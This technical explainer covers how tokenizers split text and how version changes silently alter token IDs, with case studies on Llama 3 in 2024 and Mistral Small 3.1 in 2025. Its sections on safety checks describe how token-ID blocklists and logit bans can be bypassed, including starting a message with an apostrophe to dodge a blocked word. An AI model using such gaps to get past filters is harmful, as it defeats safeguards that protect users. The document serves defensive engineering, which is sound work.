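# How tokenizer changes affect prompts, input filters and safety tests

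## What a tokenizer does and what its version includes

A tokenizer is the software, together with its data files, that converts text into the numbers a language model reads and converts the model's output back into text. It cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number, called the token ID, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model receives the user's text only as these IDs. It was trained on text cut in one particular way, and it works best when later text is cut the same way.

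The way a tokenizer splits text can change. A developer may correct a vocabulary file, the maintainers of a software library may rewrite the code that applies it, or a company that runs a model for customers may replace the tokenizer along with the model. The model then receives different numbers for the same text, usually without any program reporting an error. This can affect ordinary prompts as well as the safety measures that developers put around a model, such as lists of forbidden words, classifiers that screen users' messages, length limits, and stored tests that record how the model answered harmful requests. Only some of these measures depend on how a tokenizer splits text.

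### One text through every stage

Hugging Face, a company whose free libraries many developers use to load and run models, makes a small open model called SmolLM3. The SmolLM3 tokenizer converts the text "Hello world" into two IDs, 9906 and 1917. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) gives this example and describes the stages that produce such IDs.

The normalizer comes first and rewrites characters. SmolLM3's tokenizer keeps the capital H, but the tokenizer of the "uncased" version of BERT, a Google text model, would lower-case it. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows the BERT tokenizer turning "Héllò hôw are ü?" into "hello how are u?". Changing only the case can change every token in a word. *Tokenizer decasing* reports that in the tokenizer of multilingual-e5-base, "Amsterdam" is one token and "amsterdam" is three, with no token in common. A classifier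 trained on lower-case text therefore needs its normalizer, but some classifiers lost theirs with version 5 of the Transformers library.

Next the pre-tokenizer cuts the text into chunks, here "Hello" and " world", with the space attached to the second. No token can span two chunks. The rule for cutting is usually a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, and it varies widely between models. For example, three tokenizers split the sentence "Hello, how are  you?", with two spaces before "you", in different ways. BERT's produces six chunks and discards the spaces. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a tokenizer that produces seven, because it keeps all the spaces and makes the extra one a separate chunk. The tokenizer for Google's T5 produces four, leaves the comma and question mark attached to their words, and ignores the second space. A mistake in this pattern can mis-split text throughout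 a model's use, and one was discovered in Mistral Small 3.1 in 2025.

The subword method then divides each chunk into tokens from the vocabulary and looks up their IDs. SmolLM3's vocabulary contains both chunks of "Hello world" whole, so each becomes one token. A post-processor may then add special tokens, which are reserved for marking structure. In Hugging Face's illustration, the list of IDs becomes 1, 9906, 1917, 2, where 1 marks the beginning and 2 the end. The subword method never splits special tokens, and decoding omits them by default, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*.

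A conversation also needs a chat template, which runs before any of these stages and combines a list of messages and their roles into a single text. For SmolLM3, that text contains a system message, a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's words, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The tokenizer converts the markers into special tokens and the words into ordinary ones. In training, the model learned to use each marker to interpret the text that follows it.

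Decoding converts IDs back to text. It restores "Hello world" exactly, but some text comes back changed. In Hugging Face's *The tokenization pipeline*, "Hello, y'all! How are you 😁 ?" comes back from a simple tokenizer as "Hello , y ' all ! How are you ?". The emoji was lost because it wasn't in the vocabulary, and the decoder put a space between adjacent tokens.

### How merge rules split a word

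Most current language models split text into subwords with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pieces according to an ordered list of merge rules. Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* derives such a list from five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The pair u and g is the most frequent, with 20 occurrences, so the first rule joins them into "ug". Training then recounts the pairs, treating "ug" as a single piece. The second rule joins u and n, which occur together 16 times, and the third joins h and "ug" into "hug". The tokenizer splits new text by applying the rules in the order training produced them.

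That order is as much a part of the tokenizer as the vocabulary. Suppose a slightly different toy vocabulary contains the letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u, with IDs 0 to 6, and five longer tokens: "ug" (7), "gs" (8), "hug" (9), "un" (10) and "hugs" (11). Here is "hugs" tokenized with five merge rules, first in their original order and then with the first two swapped.

| Step | Original order | Pieces | Altered order | Pieces |
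|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | h, u, g, s | | h, u, g, s |
| 1 | u + g → ug | h, ug, s | g + s → gs | h, u, gs |
| 2 | g + s → gs | h, ug, s | u + g → ug | h, u, gs |
| 3 | h + ug → hug | hug, s | h + ug → hug | h, u, gs |
| 4 | u + n → un | hug, s | u + n → un | h, u, gs |
| 5 | hug + s → hugs | hugs | hug + s → hugs | h, u, gs |

The original list produces one token, ID 11. The altered list produces three, IDs 2, 6 and 8, because g joins s first and is no longer available to join u. The vocabulary and rules are the same in both cases, except for the order of the rules. "Hug" and "unhug" split as they did before, so a quick test on those words would miss the change. Token 11 is still in the vocabulary, but the altered list can no longer produce it from any text.

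Real merge lists contain many such conflicts. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in cl100k, an OpenAI tokenizer, where merge number 20,252 uses up a piece that merge 53,058 would have needed. The resulting splits can look odd. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing" (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

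### WordPiece and Unigram

WordPiece, which Google developed for BERT, keeps only its vocabulary, not the merge rules learned in training. It splits off the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, then repeats the search on what remains. In an example from Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, "hugs" becomes "hug" and "##s", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Applying the learned merges in order would have given "hu" and "##gs". If the search fails at any point, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token. If the vocabulary lacks the letter m, for example, "mug" and "bum" both become that token, and a classifier behind this tokenizer could not tell them apart. Adding or deleting one vocabulary entry can therefore change the way many words are split.

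Unigram stores a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and chooses the split whose probabilities have the largest product. In Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, "un" has probability 16/210 and "hug" 15/210, so splitting "unhug" into "un" and "hug" scores about 0.0054. The split "un", "h", "ug" scores about a tenth of that. Trying every split would take too long for long words, so the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best split up to each position in the word. Two splits can tie, as "p" plus "ug" and "pu" plus "g" do for "pug" at 0.0077, and the program then takes whichever it encounters first. Hugging Face expects few ties with a large corpus, but when two splits score nearly the same, a small change to the stored probabilities could reverse the choice.

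### Canonical tokenization and prompt boundaries

Many different token sequences spell the same text. They can be represented as a graph in which each position in the text is a point, and each vocabulary entry that matches the text between two positions is an arrow from one to the other. Every path from the first point to the last is a possible split. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses this kind of graph to sample splits at random. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and Vieira and colleagues count hundreds for even "Hello, world". A model's own tokenizer returns just one of them, called the canonical tokenization, which is the form the text took in the model's training.

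There is a simple test for it. Decode a sequence of IDs into text, tokenize the text again, and compare the two sequences:

encode(decode(T)) = T

In GPT-2, the IDs 12898, 77 and 591 decode to "thanks", but tokenizing "thanks" gives the single ID 27547, so the three-ID sequence is non-canonical. The reverse test, which encodes a text, decodes it and compares the characters, is much weaker because any tokenizer that loses no characters will pass, including one with two merge rules in the wrong order. Whether a sequence is canonical also depends on the tokenizer. In the toy example, ID 11 is the canonical form of "hugs" under one list and non-canonical under the other, but a model trained with the first list has still learned "hugs" as ID 11.

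Non-canonical sequences tend to arise at prompt boundaries, where parts of an input meet. In a canonical sequence, two tokens can be adjacent only if no merge rule would have joined text across the boundary between them. For BPE, a sequence is canonical exactly when every neighbouring pair in it is canonical. Hayase and colleagues prove this but also show that a pre-tokenizer complicates this rule when its pattern depends on the text ahead. In OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, two single-space tokens in a row are non-canonical on their own because the vocabulary has a token for a double space, but the sequence becomes canonical when the digit 0 follows them.

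How text is split into tokens between messages depends on the chat template and on how the software assembles the conversation. Mistral, a French AI company, described four versions of its format in a guide it has since deprecated. In the first version, the markers around a user's message were ordinary strings with spaces on both sides. In the second, they became special tokens, with IDs 3 and 4, and some of the spaces were removed. The third kept that layout for plain conversation, and the last, Tekken, has no added spaces. The spaces came from SentencePiece, the library behind the earlier tokenizers, which puts a space in front of every text it encodes. Mistral's software encodes each message separately, so it gets a space per message. Transformers comes closer to joining the conversation into a single string before encoding it, an approach that requires writing those spaces into the template.

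Models predict the next text poorly when a prompt ends in the middle of what would have been one token. Given "Hello wor", OLMo 2 assigns "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because in training it saw " world" as one token and never as " wor" plus "ld". After "Hello" alone, it assigns " world" a probability of 0.03, some sixty times as high, even though the prompt contains less of the answer. In languages without spaces, the problem can occur even when the prompt ends with a complete word. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that up to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese do not coincide with token boundaries. *SuperBPE* (2025) observes that chat models avoid this problem where special tokens separate the user's message from the reply, because no ordinary token could have crossed that boundary.

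### Where a version can hide

No single version number covers all of this. Even the vocabulary and merge files can change under a fixed name. The loading function in Hugging Face's Tokenizers library fetches the "main" revision by default. "Main" is a branch that the owner of the files can update, so the same line of code may load different merge rules later.

A tokenizer also has configuration files, which can determine which normalizer and pre-tokenizer run, which special tokens the software adds, and which tokenizer class it loads. When the setting ignore_merges is on, the tokenizer doesn't apply the merge rules to a chunk that the vocabulary contains whole. In the toy example with the altered order, switching it on would bring "hugs" back to ID 11. This one true-or-false value can therefore undo the effect of a changed merge file, or change the token IDs when the merge file is the same.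 The chat template is a small program that Transformers keeps in the tokenizer's configuration, and people edit it separately from everything else. Early users of Mistral's models did so, and Mistral acknowledges that some got better results by adjusting the spaces.

A tokenizer's version also includes the library release. Version 4 of Transformers had two implementations of each tokenizer, one in Python and one in Rust, and Hugging Face acknowledges that discrepancies between them caused "subtle bugs". Version 5 prefers a single implementation and defines a tokenizer's stages in the library's code, separately from the trained vocabulary. An upgrade can therefore change how text is split even if the vocabulary file stays the same. Implementations can also apply the same merge rules differently. The textbook procedure goes through the list once, from top to bottom, while the Tokenizers library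 repeatedly applies the earliest rule that fits until none does. If the rule for "hug" stood above the rule for "ug", the textbook procedure would leave "hug" as "h" and "ug", while the library would produce "hug". Hayase and colleagues found that the merge list of Meta's Llama 3 is out of order in this way.

The Tokenizers library depends on Unicode tables, which classify every character as a letter, a digit, a mark and so on. GPT-2's splitting pattern uses these classes. TorchLean's *NN.API.Text.Unicode*, which reimplements that pattern in the Lean programming language, has to include its own tables, taken from Unicode 15.1.0. The Tokenizers library gets its tables from other packages. docs.rs' *Module pre_tokenizers*, a page on a documentation site for Rust software, lists version ranges rather than exact versions for the packages that release 0.23.1 needs, so two builds of the same release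 could contain different tables. Those builds might split some text differently, but this is only an inference from the mechanism, and it would probably affect few characters, mainly those that Unicode has recently added or reclassified.

Customers of a hosted model can inspect almost none of this. They send messages, the provider applies the template and the tokenizer, and the model's name may be the only version information they can see. A new name may or may not mean a new tokenizer, and customers have no tokenizer files to compare.

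### Why a wrong split raises no error

A language model has no step that rejects malformed input the way a compiler rejects a malformed program. Its input is a list of integers, and every integer in the vocabulary's range stands for some token. The list carries no record of the text it came from or the rules that produced it. At each position, the model uses the softmax function to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax never returns exactly zero. Every possible sequence therefore gets some probability, canonical or not, as Vieira and colleagues point out. Given "Hello wor", OLMo 2 continues rather than halting, but the continuation is less likely to be what the user wanted.

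An ID beyond the end of the vocabulary would normally cause a failure, but a changed merge order or a missing normalizer produces no such ID. According to Hugging Face's *Components*, the subword method is the only mandatory part of a tokenizer, so one that has lost its normalizer still loads and runs. Logs that store decoded text are little help in detecting these changes, since "hugs" looks the same whether it was one token or three.

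### What each kind of check reads

How a tokenizer change affects a safety check depends on what input the check takes and which tokenizer produced it. A service often has two tokenizers, one for the main model and one for a classifier that screens messages before the model answers.

| Check | What it reads | If the main model's tokenizer or template changes | If the classifier's tokenizer changes |
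|---|---|---|---|
| Word list on raw text | Characters | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Token-ID list for the main model | IDs from the main model's tokenizer | Can miss words or match the wrong ones | Unaffected |
| Classifier | IDs from its own tokenizer | Unaffected | Can score the same text differently |
| The model's own refusals | IDs from the main model's tokenizer, arranged by its template | Can change | Unaffected |

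Changing the tokenizer doesn't affect a word list matched against raw text, because the matching happens before the tokenizer runs. The same list can miss words in decoded text. In Hugging Face's example, the decoded text has "y ' all" in place of "y'all", so a search for "y'all" would fail.

Filters that block lists of token IDs are the most vulnerable to tokenizer changes. A filter that blocks ID 11 to keep out "hugs" misses the word if the tokenizer splits it into IDs 2, 6 and 8, and blocking those three IDs separately would also block harmless words. If the new tokenizer has a new vocabulary, ID 11 may stand for different text, which the filter would then block by mistake.

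A classifier gives the same score as before when only the main model's tokenizer changes, provided it still receives the same text. It is easier to overlook the reverse case, in which a library upgrade changes the classifier's tokenizer while the main model, perhaps hosted elsewhere, stays the same. A length limit can also make the classifier's input depend on the main model's tokenizer. If a service cuts each message to a fixed number of the main model's tokens before sending it to the classifier, and a new tokenizer needs more tokens for the same text, the classifier will miss more of the end of a long message.

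The main model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests depends on its tokenizer and chat template. Splitting the same text into different tokens can change how often the model refuses, but testing is needed to determine the direction and size of any change.

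## Llama 3 in 2024: one word, one token or three

Meta released Llama 3, a family of language models with downloadable weights, on 18 April 2024. Soon afterwards, users discovered that two widely used programs had been splitting some of its text wrongly without raising an error. In one, Hugging Face's Tokenizers library, a small update changed the token IDs of certain words. The other, llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer, was using the wrong pre-tokenizer.

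### A patch release that changed token IDs

With the Llama 3 8B tokenizer, release 0.19.0 of the Tokenizers library split the text " Arthropoda" (with a leading space) into three tokens: " Ar" (ID 1676), "throp" (98643) and "oda" (14320). Release 0.19.1 encoded it as one token, ID 112328. A user called sanderland found the difference by using each release to decode ID 112328 and encode the resulting text again. Only 0.19.1 returned the same ID.

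The cause was the ignore_merges setting. When it is on, a chunk that appears whole in the vocabulary becomes one token without going through the merge rules. According to Hugging Face's *Llama3*, Llama 3's tokenizer is based on tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, and handles such chunks this way. In the Tokenizers library, the setting is off by default, according to Hugging Face's *Models*. With it off, the merge rules left " Arthropoda" as three tokens because no rule could join any two neighbours.

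Hayase and colleagues call a token "unreachable" if it is in the vocabulary but the tokenizer's own merge rules can't produce it. They trace Llama 3's unreachable tokens to the way Meta apparently built the tokenizer, by adding merges for more languages to OpenAI's cl100k. The IDs of " Arthropoda" and its three pieces fit this account. The cl100k vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, and the pieces have IDs below that number while the whole word has one above it. According to a forum answer in *Why there are way more merges then vocabulary tokens in llama-3 model*, Meta's original file doesn't record which merge created each token, so the script that converts the file to Hugging Face's format lists every pair of vocabulary entries that could have formed each token. The converted file therefore has far more merge rules than tokens.

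Both the library and the model's files had to change. In *Add ignore_merges*, pcuenq, a Hugging Face employee, added the setting to a tokenizer file in one of Meta's Llama 3 repositories. The only line in the notes for release 0.19.1 is "add serialization for ignore_merges", which means the library could now save the setting to a tokenizer file and load it again. Someone who upgraded the library but kept an old copy of the file would probably still have got three tokens, because the setting is off by default.

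Few users would have guessed from that line that their token IDs would change. The release notes for 0.19.0, reproduced in the automated update request *Update dependency tokenizers to ^0.19.0*, had marked a different change with "BREAKING CHANGE" and a row of siren emojis, but the notes for 0.19.1 had no such label. In common packaging systems, the "^0.19.0" in the request's title accepts any later 0.19 release. A project with that requirement could therefore receive 0.19.1 at its next installation without anyone editing a file, unless it had locked the exact version.

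Sanderland accepted the new behaviour as correct, having good evidence that Llama 3 had seen the single token in training, but complained that the announcement should have been "a little louder", with advice such as retokenizing all training data for the affected models. Anyone who had prepared training data with 0.19.0 had stored the three-token form, and upgrading the library would not correct those stored IDs. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / huggingface/tokenizers issues and pull requests* lists the report as "Breaking changes in v0.19.1 for tiktoken/llama3", closed after seven comments with the label "Stale".

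### Converted files with no pre-tokenizer name

The llama.cpp program loads a model from a single GGUF file, which holds both the weights and the tokenizer data. Someone first has to convert the developer's files to this format. Most people then quantize the result, storing the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Volunteers publish many of these converted files.

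Early conversions of Llama 3 recorded its vocabulary and merge rules but not the name of its pre-tokenizer, so llama.cpp split text into chunks with a default pattern. Llama 3's pattern has specific rules for contractions, punctuation and numbers. For example, it allows at most three digits in a chunk, so a string of eight 3s becomes "333", "333" and "33". A different pattern can therefore produce different tokens even when the vocabulary and merge rules are correct.

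Georgi Gerganov (ggerganov) led the repair in late April 2024. Reviewers discussed it from 26 to 28 April, according to the history of his *llama : improve BPE pre-processing + LLaMA 3 and Deepseek support* (2024). The finished change, *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization (#6920)*, with Jaggzh and Mahi as co-authors, added a field for the pre-tokenizer's name to the GGUF file. The converter fills in this field by running the model's tokenizer on a reference text and looking up a hash, or short fingerprint, of the resulting IDs.

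Files made before the change still lacked the name. The code that ink-splatters copied in *llama.cpp choosing BPE pre-tokenizer logic* shows how llama.cpp handled each possibility:

| Pre-tokenizer name in the file | What llama.cpp did |
|---|---|
| A name it knew, such as "llama-bpe" | Used that model's pattern |
| No name | Used the default pattern and printed a warning |
| "default" | Used the default pattern without this warning |
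| A name it did not know | Stopped with an error |

Between two rows of asterisks, the warning read "GENERATION QUALITY WILL BE DEGRADED!" and "CONSIDER REGENERATING THE MODEL". For many users this was the first sign of a problem, although their files had split text the same way before the warning existed. In *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, smcleod wrote that many quantized versions of Llama 3 lacked the pre-tokenizer name and asked one publisher whether its files were among them. In *Missing pre-tokenizer type, model should be regenerated*, James3 reported the same warning for a file of Cohere's Command R model.

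To regenerate a model, publishers had to convert the original weights again with the new converter, quantize the result and publish new files, which users then had to download. Even a recent copy of llama.cpp did not guarantee a correct file. In *Missing pre-tokenizer type*, a publisher who had downloaded the program only the day before was surprised to hear of the warning. The publisher had probably used the one of llama.cpp's two conversion scripts that did not yet support Llama 3, and later posted corrected files. When JohannesGaessler reported the warning for another set of files in *GGUF files have tokenizer issues*, their publisher replied that it had made them after the fix and promised to investigate.

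The April change did not fix words like " Arthropoda", because llama.cpp still applied the merge rules to chunks that were in the vocabulary. Fei and Gerganov fixed this in *llama : lookup word in vocab before doing BPE merges (#7193)*. They added the Vietnamese word "Việt" to the stored tests, with the single expected ID 101798. They also extended a test program that decodes every token in the vocabulary and checks that its text encodes back to one token. That test would have caught " Arthropoda", but the project had disabled it in routine runs because it was slow. The new lookup ran only if the model file specified Llama 3's pre-tokenizer, so an old file without that setting got neither fix, even in a recent version of the program.

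In *I've received a report of an issue with with loading these GGUFs*, grimjim found that the converter was labelling some later conversions of Llama 3 models "smaug-bpe" instead of "llama-bpe", and programs built on an older llama.cpp could not load the files. Another participant suggested that Llama 3's tokenizer files had changed after release, so the label depended on when someone had copied them. The code in *tokenizer : BPE fixes (#7530)* gives both labels the same splitting pattern, which suggests that they differed in the vocabulary lookup. grimjim got the files to load by changing the label to "llama-bpe" with a small script, without converting the weights again. If the labels did differ in the lookup, this edit also changed how some words were split.

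Users blamed the tokenizer for some faults it didn't cause. In *Llama3 GGUF conversion with merged LORA Adapter seems to lose training data*, Sneakr describes fine-tuning Llama 3 to say that it had a different identity and maker. The model did so in Python, but after conversion to GGUF it named Llama and Meta again, though it kept its trained style of speech. Some users reported that editing the splitting pattern restored the trained answer. However, *llama 3 bug found with gguf losing data* links to a later post whose title suggests that llama.cpp probably had no such tokenizer fault. The episode is therefore weak evidence about tokenization. The general reports of poor output from this period are also weak evidence, because they rest on users' impressions rather than measurements, and on a warning that llama.cpp printed for every file without a name, regardless of output quality.

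### The same check in 2026

The llama.cpp converter now stops with an error when it doesn't recognize a model's tokenizer. In a 2026 forum thread titled *The BPE pre-tokenizer was not recognized!*, a user reported getting that error after fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trying to convert it. The fingerprint of the model's tokenizer was not on the converter's list, and updating the Transformers library didn't help. One reply suggested converting the original model with the same copy of llama.cpp. If that worked, the fine-tuning software had probably altered or omitted a tokenizer file, and if it failed, llama.cpp probably lacked support for the model.

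The same reply warned against adding the fingerprint to the list by hand, because a wrong entry would let the conversion succeed but produce a model that splits text incorrectly. The user added it anyway, assigning it to the existing "qwen2" pre-tokenizer, and considered the problem solved. The llama.cpp maintainers soon fixed the problem in the official code. The thread contains no comparison of token IDs before and after the manual edit, so it doesn't show that "qwen2" was the right choice.

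A model can still be converted without a pre-tokenizer name if a project uses its own conversion scripts. raphaelbgr's undated proposal, *fix: add missing pre-tokenizer type for GPT-2 BPE models*, describes this in BitNet, a Microsoft project for very compact models. One script omitted the name and another always wrote "default". The resulting models produced incoherent text even though their weights were correct. After raphaelbgr corrected the scripts and converted the model again, its output was coherent. The script that wrote "default" is arguably worse, because the 2024 version of llama.cpp accepted that name without the warning.

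### What the change would do to a list of token IDs

These reports, from 2024 or later, describe changed IDs, poor output and files that would not load. None documents a safety filter that failed, so the effect on a filter has to be inferred from the mechanism, but the IDs for " Arthropoda" make the inference simple.

If a service tries to block the word by checking the token IDs in users' messages, the result depends on which release created its list of blocked IDs and which release splits the message.

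| What the filter looks for | Message split by 0.19.0 (1676, 98643, 14320) | Message split by 0.19.1 (112328) |
|---|---|---|
| ID 112328 | Misses the word | Blocks it |
| The sequence 1676, 98643, 14320 | Blocks it | Misses the word |
| Any one of those three IDs | Blocks it, along with other words that contain a piece | Misses the word |
| The text "Arthropoda", after decoding | Blocks it | Blocks it |

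A service that wrote its list under 0.19.0 would have stopped matching the word when it upgraded, and a service with the newer list would have missed it on any machine still running 0.19.0. Listing both forms would cover these two releases, but not other splits of the word. It would also miss the word at the start of a line, because token 112328 includes the space in front.

Developers also use token IDs to control what a model writes. Before choosing each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit bias is a number that the developer adds to the score of a chosen ID. If z is a token's logit and b its bias, the probability of token i becomes

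p(i) = exp(z(i) + b(i)) / Σ exp(z(j) + b(j))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A bias of −5 divides the token's odds by about 148, and a bias of −100 in effect bans it. OpenAI has offered this control in its programming interface under the name logit_bias, with values from −100 to 100. Transformers has a related option, bad_words_ids, which takes sequences of IDs. When the model has just written all but the last ID of a listed sequence, the software blocks the last one.

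Output bans can fail even if nobody changes the tokenizer after writing the list. A developer who encoded " Arthropoda" under 0.19.0 would have got three IDs and banned that sequence. But Llama 3 had apparently learned the word as a single token, ID 112328, whichever library release the developer used. The model could therefore have output that token, and the ban would not have applied.

The reverse ban is also incomplete. If the developer bans ID 112328, the model can still write " Ar", "throp" and "oda" one after another. The ban makes this longer spelling more likely, though it remains unlikely at any one point. Suppose the model gives the single token a probability of 0.9 and " Ar" a probability of 0.001 (both numbers are invented). With the single token removed, the other probabilities add up to 0.1 and are scaled up to total 1, so the probability of " Ar" rises tenfold, to 0.01.

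Banning the first piece, " Ar", would close that route but could also block harmless words that begin with it. *Antislop* (2025), which presents a method for removing overused phrases from a model's writing, criticises token bans for this kind of false positive. Its software checks the text after every new token and acts only when a whole banned word or phrase has appeared. It then returns to the token where the phrase began, lowers that token's probability and chooses again. The new probability is the old one multiplied by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1, so full strength divides the probability by ten billion.

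Matching text avoids the Llama 3 failure because both sequences of IDs decode to the same characters. The check must keep the most recent text in memory, since "Arthropoda" may arrive in three parts. A service that must never show the word also has to hold back the first parts until the check is complete. If the model generates the same token again despite its lowered probability, the *Antislop* software lets the phrase through to avoid an endless loop. That is reasonable for an overused phrase, but a safety filter would need to stop the output or withhold the text.

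## Mistral Small 3.1: a wrong splitting rule found in 2025

In March 2025, Mistral released Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters and downloadable weights. Its tokenizer came as two files, tekken.json for Mistral's mistral-common library and tokenizer.json for Hugging Face's Transformers. The files contained different pre-tokenizer patterns, so the same text could get different token IDs depending on which library loaded the model. Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* reports the error, identifies tekken.json as the authoritative source and proposes a corrected tokenizer.json.

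The file for Mistral Small 3.1 held a valid pattern, almost identical to the one in OpenAI's cl100k. That pattern suits Llama 3 but not this model. The llama.cpp files of 2024 lacked a pre-tokenizer name, which a program could detect, but this file had nothing missing.

### Two patterns, alternative by alternative

A splitting pattern is an ordered list of alternatives. At each position in the text, the software tries them in turn, cuts off whatever the first successful one matches, and starts again on the remainder. Zai and Klampanos (2026), in *Peek2*, explain the cl100k pattern this way. Mistral's two patterns each have seven alternatives, put into words here:

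| Order | Wrong pattern (tokenizer.json) | Correct pattern (tekken.json) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An apostrophe followed by s, t, re, ve, m, ll or d, in either case | Optional leading character, any number of capitals, at least one lower-case letter |
| 2 | Optional leading character, at least one letter | Optional leading character, at least one capital, any number of lower-case letters |
| 3 | One to three digits | One digit |
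| 4 | Optional space, at least one punctuation mark or symbol, any line breaks | The same, but slashes may be mixed with the line breaks |
| 5 | Whitespace ending in line breaks | The same |
| 6 | Whitespace, leaving the last space for the text that follows | The same |
| 7 | Any other whitespace | The same |

The leading character, usually the space before a word, can be anything except a letter, a digit or a line break. The correct pattern treats combining marks and letters from scripts without capitals as both capital and lower-case, but the wrong pattern doesn't treat combining marks as letters.

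Suppose a text begins with `'The'`, in straight single quotation marks. The wrong pattern splits it in three steps:

1. At the opening mark, alternative 1 matches `'T`, because the rule for contractions such as "don't" ignores case. Alternative 2 would have matched `'The` whole, but the software never reaches it.
2. At `he'`, alternative 1 fails because there is no apostrophe in front, and alternative 2 matches `he`.
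3. At the closing mark, alternative 1 finds nothing after the apostrophe. Alternative 2 can use the mark as its leading character but then finds no letter. Alternative 3 finds no digit, and alternative 4 matches the mark as punctuation.

The correct pattern needs two steps. Alternative 1 first matches `'The`, with the opening mark as its leading character, followed by the capital T and `he`. At the closing mark, alternatives 1 and 2 fail because there is no letter, alternative 3 fails because there is no digit, and alternative 4 matches.

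Mistral published the tokens that result from each pattern, with ID 1 marking the beginning of the text:

| Pattern | Chunks | Tokens | IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | `'T`, `he`, `'` | `'`, `T`, `he`, `'` | 1, 1039, 1084, 1268, 1039 |
| Correct | `'The`, `'` | `'`, `The`, `'` | 1, 1039, 1784, 1039 |

The opening mark becomes a separate token even with the correct pattern. The wrong pattern also splits the word between T and h, so the word's own token, 1784, cannot form.

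If a space precedes the opening quotation mark, both patterns produce the same three pieces: the space with the quotation mark, `The`, and the closing mark. In the wrong pattern, alternative 1 fails at the space because a space is not an apostrophe. Alternative 2 can match the space as its leading character, but it fails because the next character is a quotation mark, not a letter. Alternative 3 also fails, and alternative 4 matches the space and the mark together. Alternative 2 then matches `The` from the remaining `The'`. In the correct pattern, alternative 4 is also the first to match at the space, and it matches the same two characters. Alternative 1 then matches `The`.

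An opening bracket has the same effect as the space, because alternative 4 takes the bracket and the quotation mark together. Double or curly quotation marks never trigger the fault, because the contraction rule contains only the straight apostrophe. The fault occurs only when an apostrophe begins a chunk, which can happen at the start of a text, at the start of an unindented line or directly after a letter. For example, the name O'Toole becomes `O`, `'T`, `oole` instead of `O`, `'Toole`.

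The start of a user's message probably counts as the start of a text, because the software separates special tokens from ordinary text before it applies the pattern, and Mistral's Tekken format adds no space after the marker that opens the user's turn. If so, a filter that blocked ID 1784 would miss "The" in a message that began with `'The'`. A user could exploit this with any blocked word that begins with s, t, m, d, re, ve or ll.

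### When a different chunk changes the tokens

The two patterns differ in far more chunks than tokens. In the identifier `sendText`, the wrong pattern's alternative 2 matches all eight letters as one chunk. The correct pattern's alternative 1 matches `send`, stops at the capital T, and then matches `Text` as a second chunk. The token IDs are probably the same in both cases. No token can span two chunks, so a vocabulary learned with the correct pattern should contain no token that runs from a lower-case letter into a capital. Without such a token, the merge rules cannot join anything across that boundary, even when the wrong pattern leaves the identifier in one chunk.

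Numbers work the same way. The wrong pattern splits "2025" into `202` and `5`, while the correct one splits it into four single digits. If the vocabulary has no multi-digit tokens, both patterns produce the same four tokens.

The wrong pattern changes the tokens when it cuts through text that would otherwise have been a single token. If `'sendText'` begins a line, the correct pattern splits it into `'send`, `Text` and `'`, but the wrong one splits it into `'s`, `endText` and `'`, so the tokenizer can't produce "send" as one token. Code comments can be affected too. When a line ends in a semicolon and the next begins with two slashes, the correct pattern puts the semicolon, the line break and the slashes in one chunk, but the wrong one cuts before the slashes.

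Scripts with combining marks suffer most. The Hindi word हिन्दी ("Hindi") consists of six characters, of which three are letters and three are marks attached to them. With the wrong pattern, each mark ends the run of letters before it:

| Chunk | Characters | How the wrong pattern matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The letter ha | Alternative 2, which stops at the next mark |
| 2 | The vowel sign i, the letter na | Alternative 2, with the sign as the leading character |
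| 3 | The virama (a mark that removes a letter's built-in vowel), the letter da | Alternative 2, with the virama as the leading character |
| 4 | The vowel sign ī | Alternative 4, as if it were punctuation |

The correct pattern matches the whole word with alternative 1. The part for capitals first matches all six characters, then backtracks by one, because the part for lower-case letters must match at least one character. The word is therefore a single chunk, which the subword method may turn into one token or several. With the wrong pattern, the word always becomes at least four tokens.

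Llama 3 always cuts Hindi words this way, which is correct for Llama 3 because Meta trained the model on text split the same way. In an English example from Zai and Klampanos, the cl100k pattern cuts `'Does` after the D. They call this a bug, but their faster replacement for the pattern reproduces it on purpose. They note that removing it might require retraining the tokenizer or even the model. A pattern can therefore be judged right or wrong only for a particular model.

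### Models trained from the faulty file

In the discussion of its correction, Mistral AI estimated that the two tokenizers differed on "less than a 1% of tokens". It did not say what text the estimate was based on, but a low figure is plausible if both tokenizers usually split identifiers and numbers the same way.

One commenter believed that Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B used this tokenizer and asked whether Alibaba had trained the model with the error. Mistral neither confirmed nor denied this, and the thread has no evidence for it. Qwen files can look faulty even when they are correct. According to the description of a llama.cpp change, *unicode : add custom Qwen2 regex handler to fix segfault on long input*, Qwen2's pattern differs from Llama 3's only in its rule for digits.

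Mistral answered that anyone who had trained a model from Mistral Small 3.1 before the fix in Transformers had loaded a "broken" tokenizer if they used the Hugging Face tokenizer rather than mistral-common. It wrote that such a model might perform less well and take longer to train, but that further training should reduce the effect over time.

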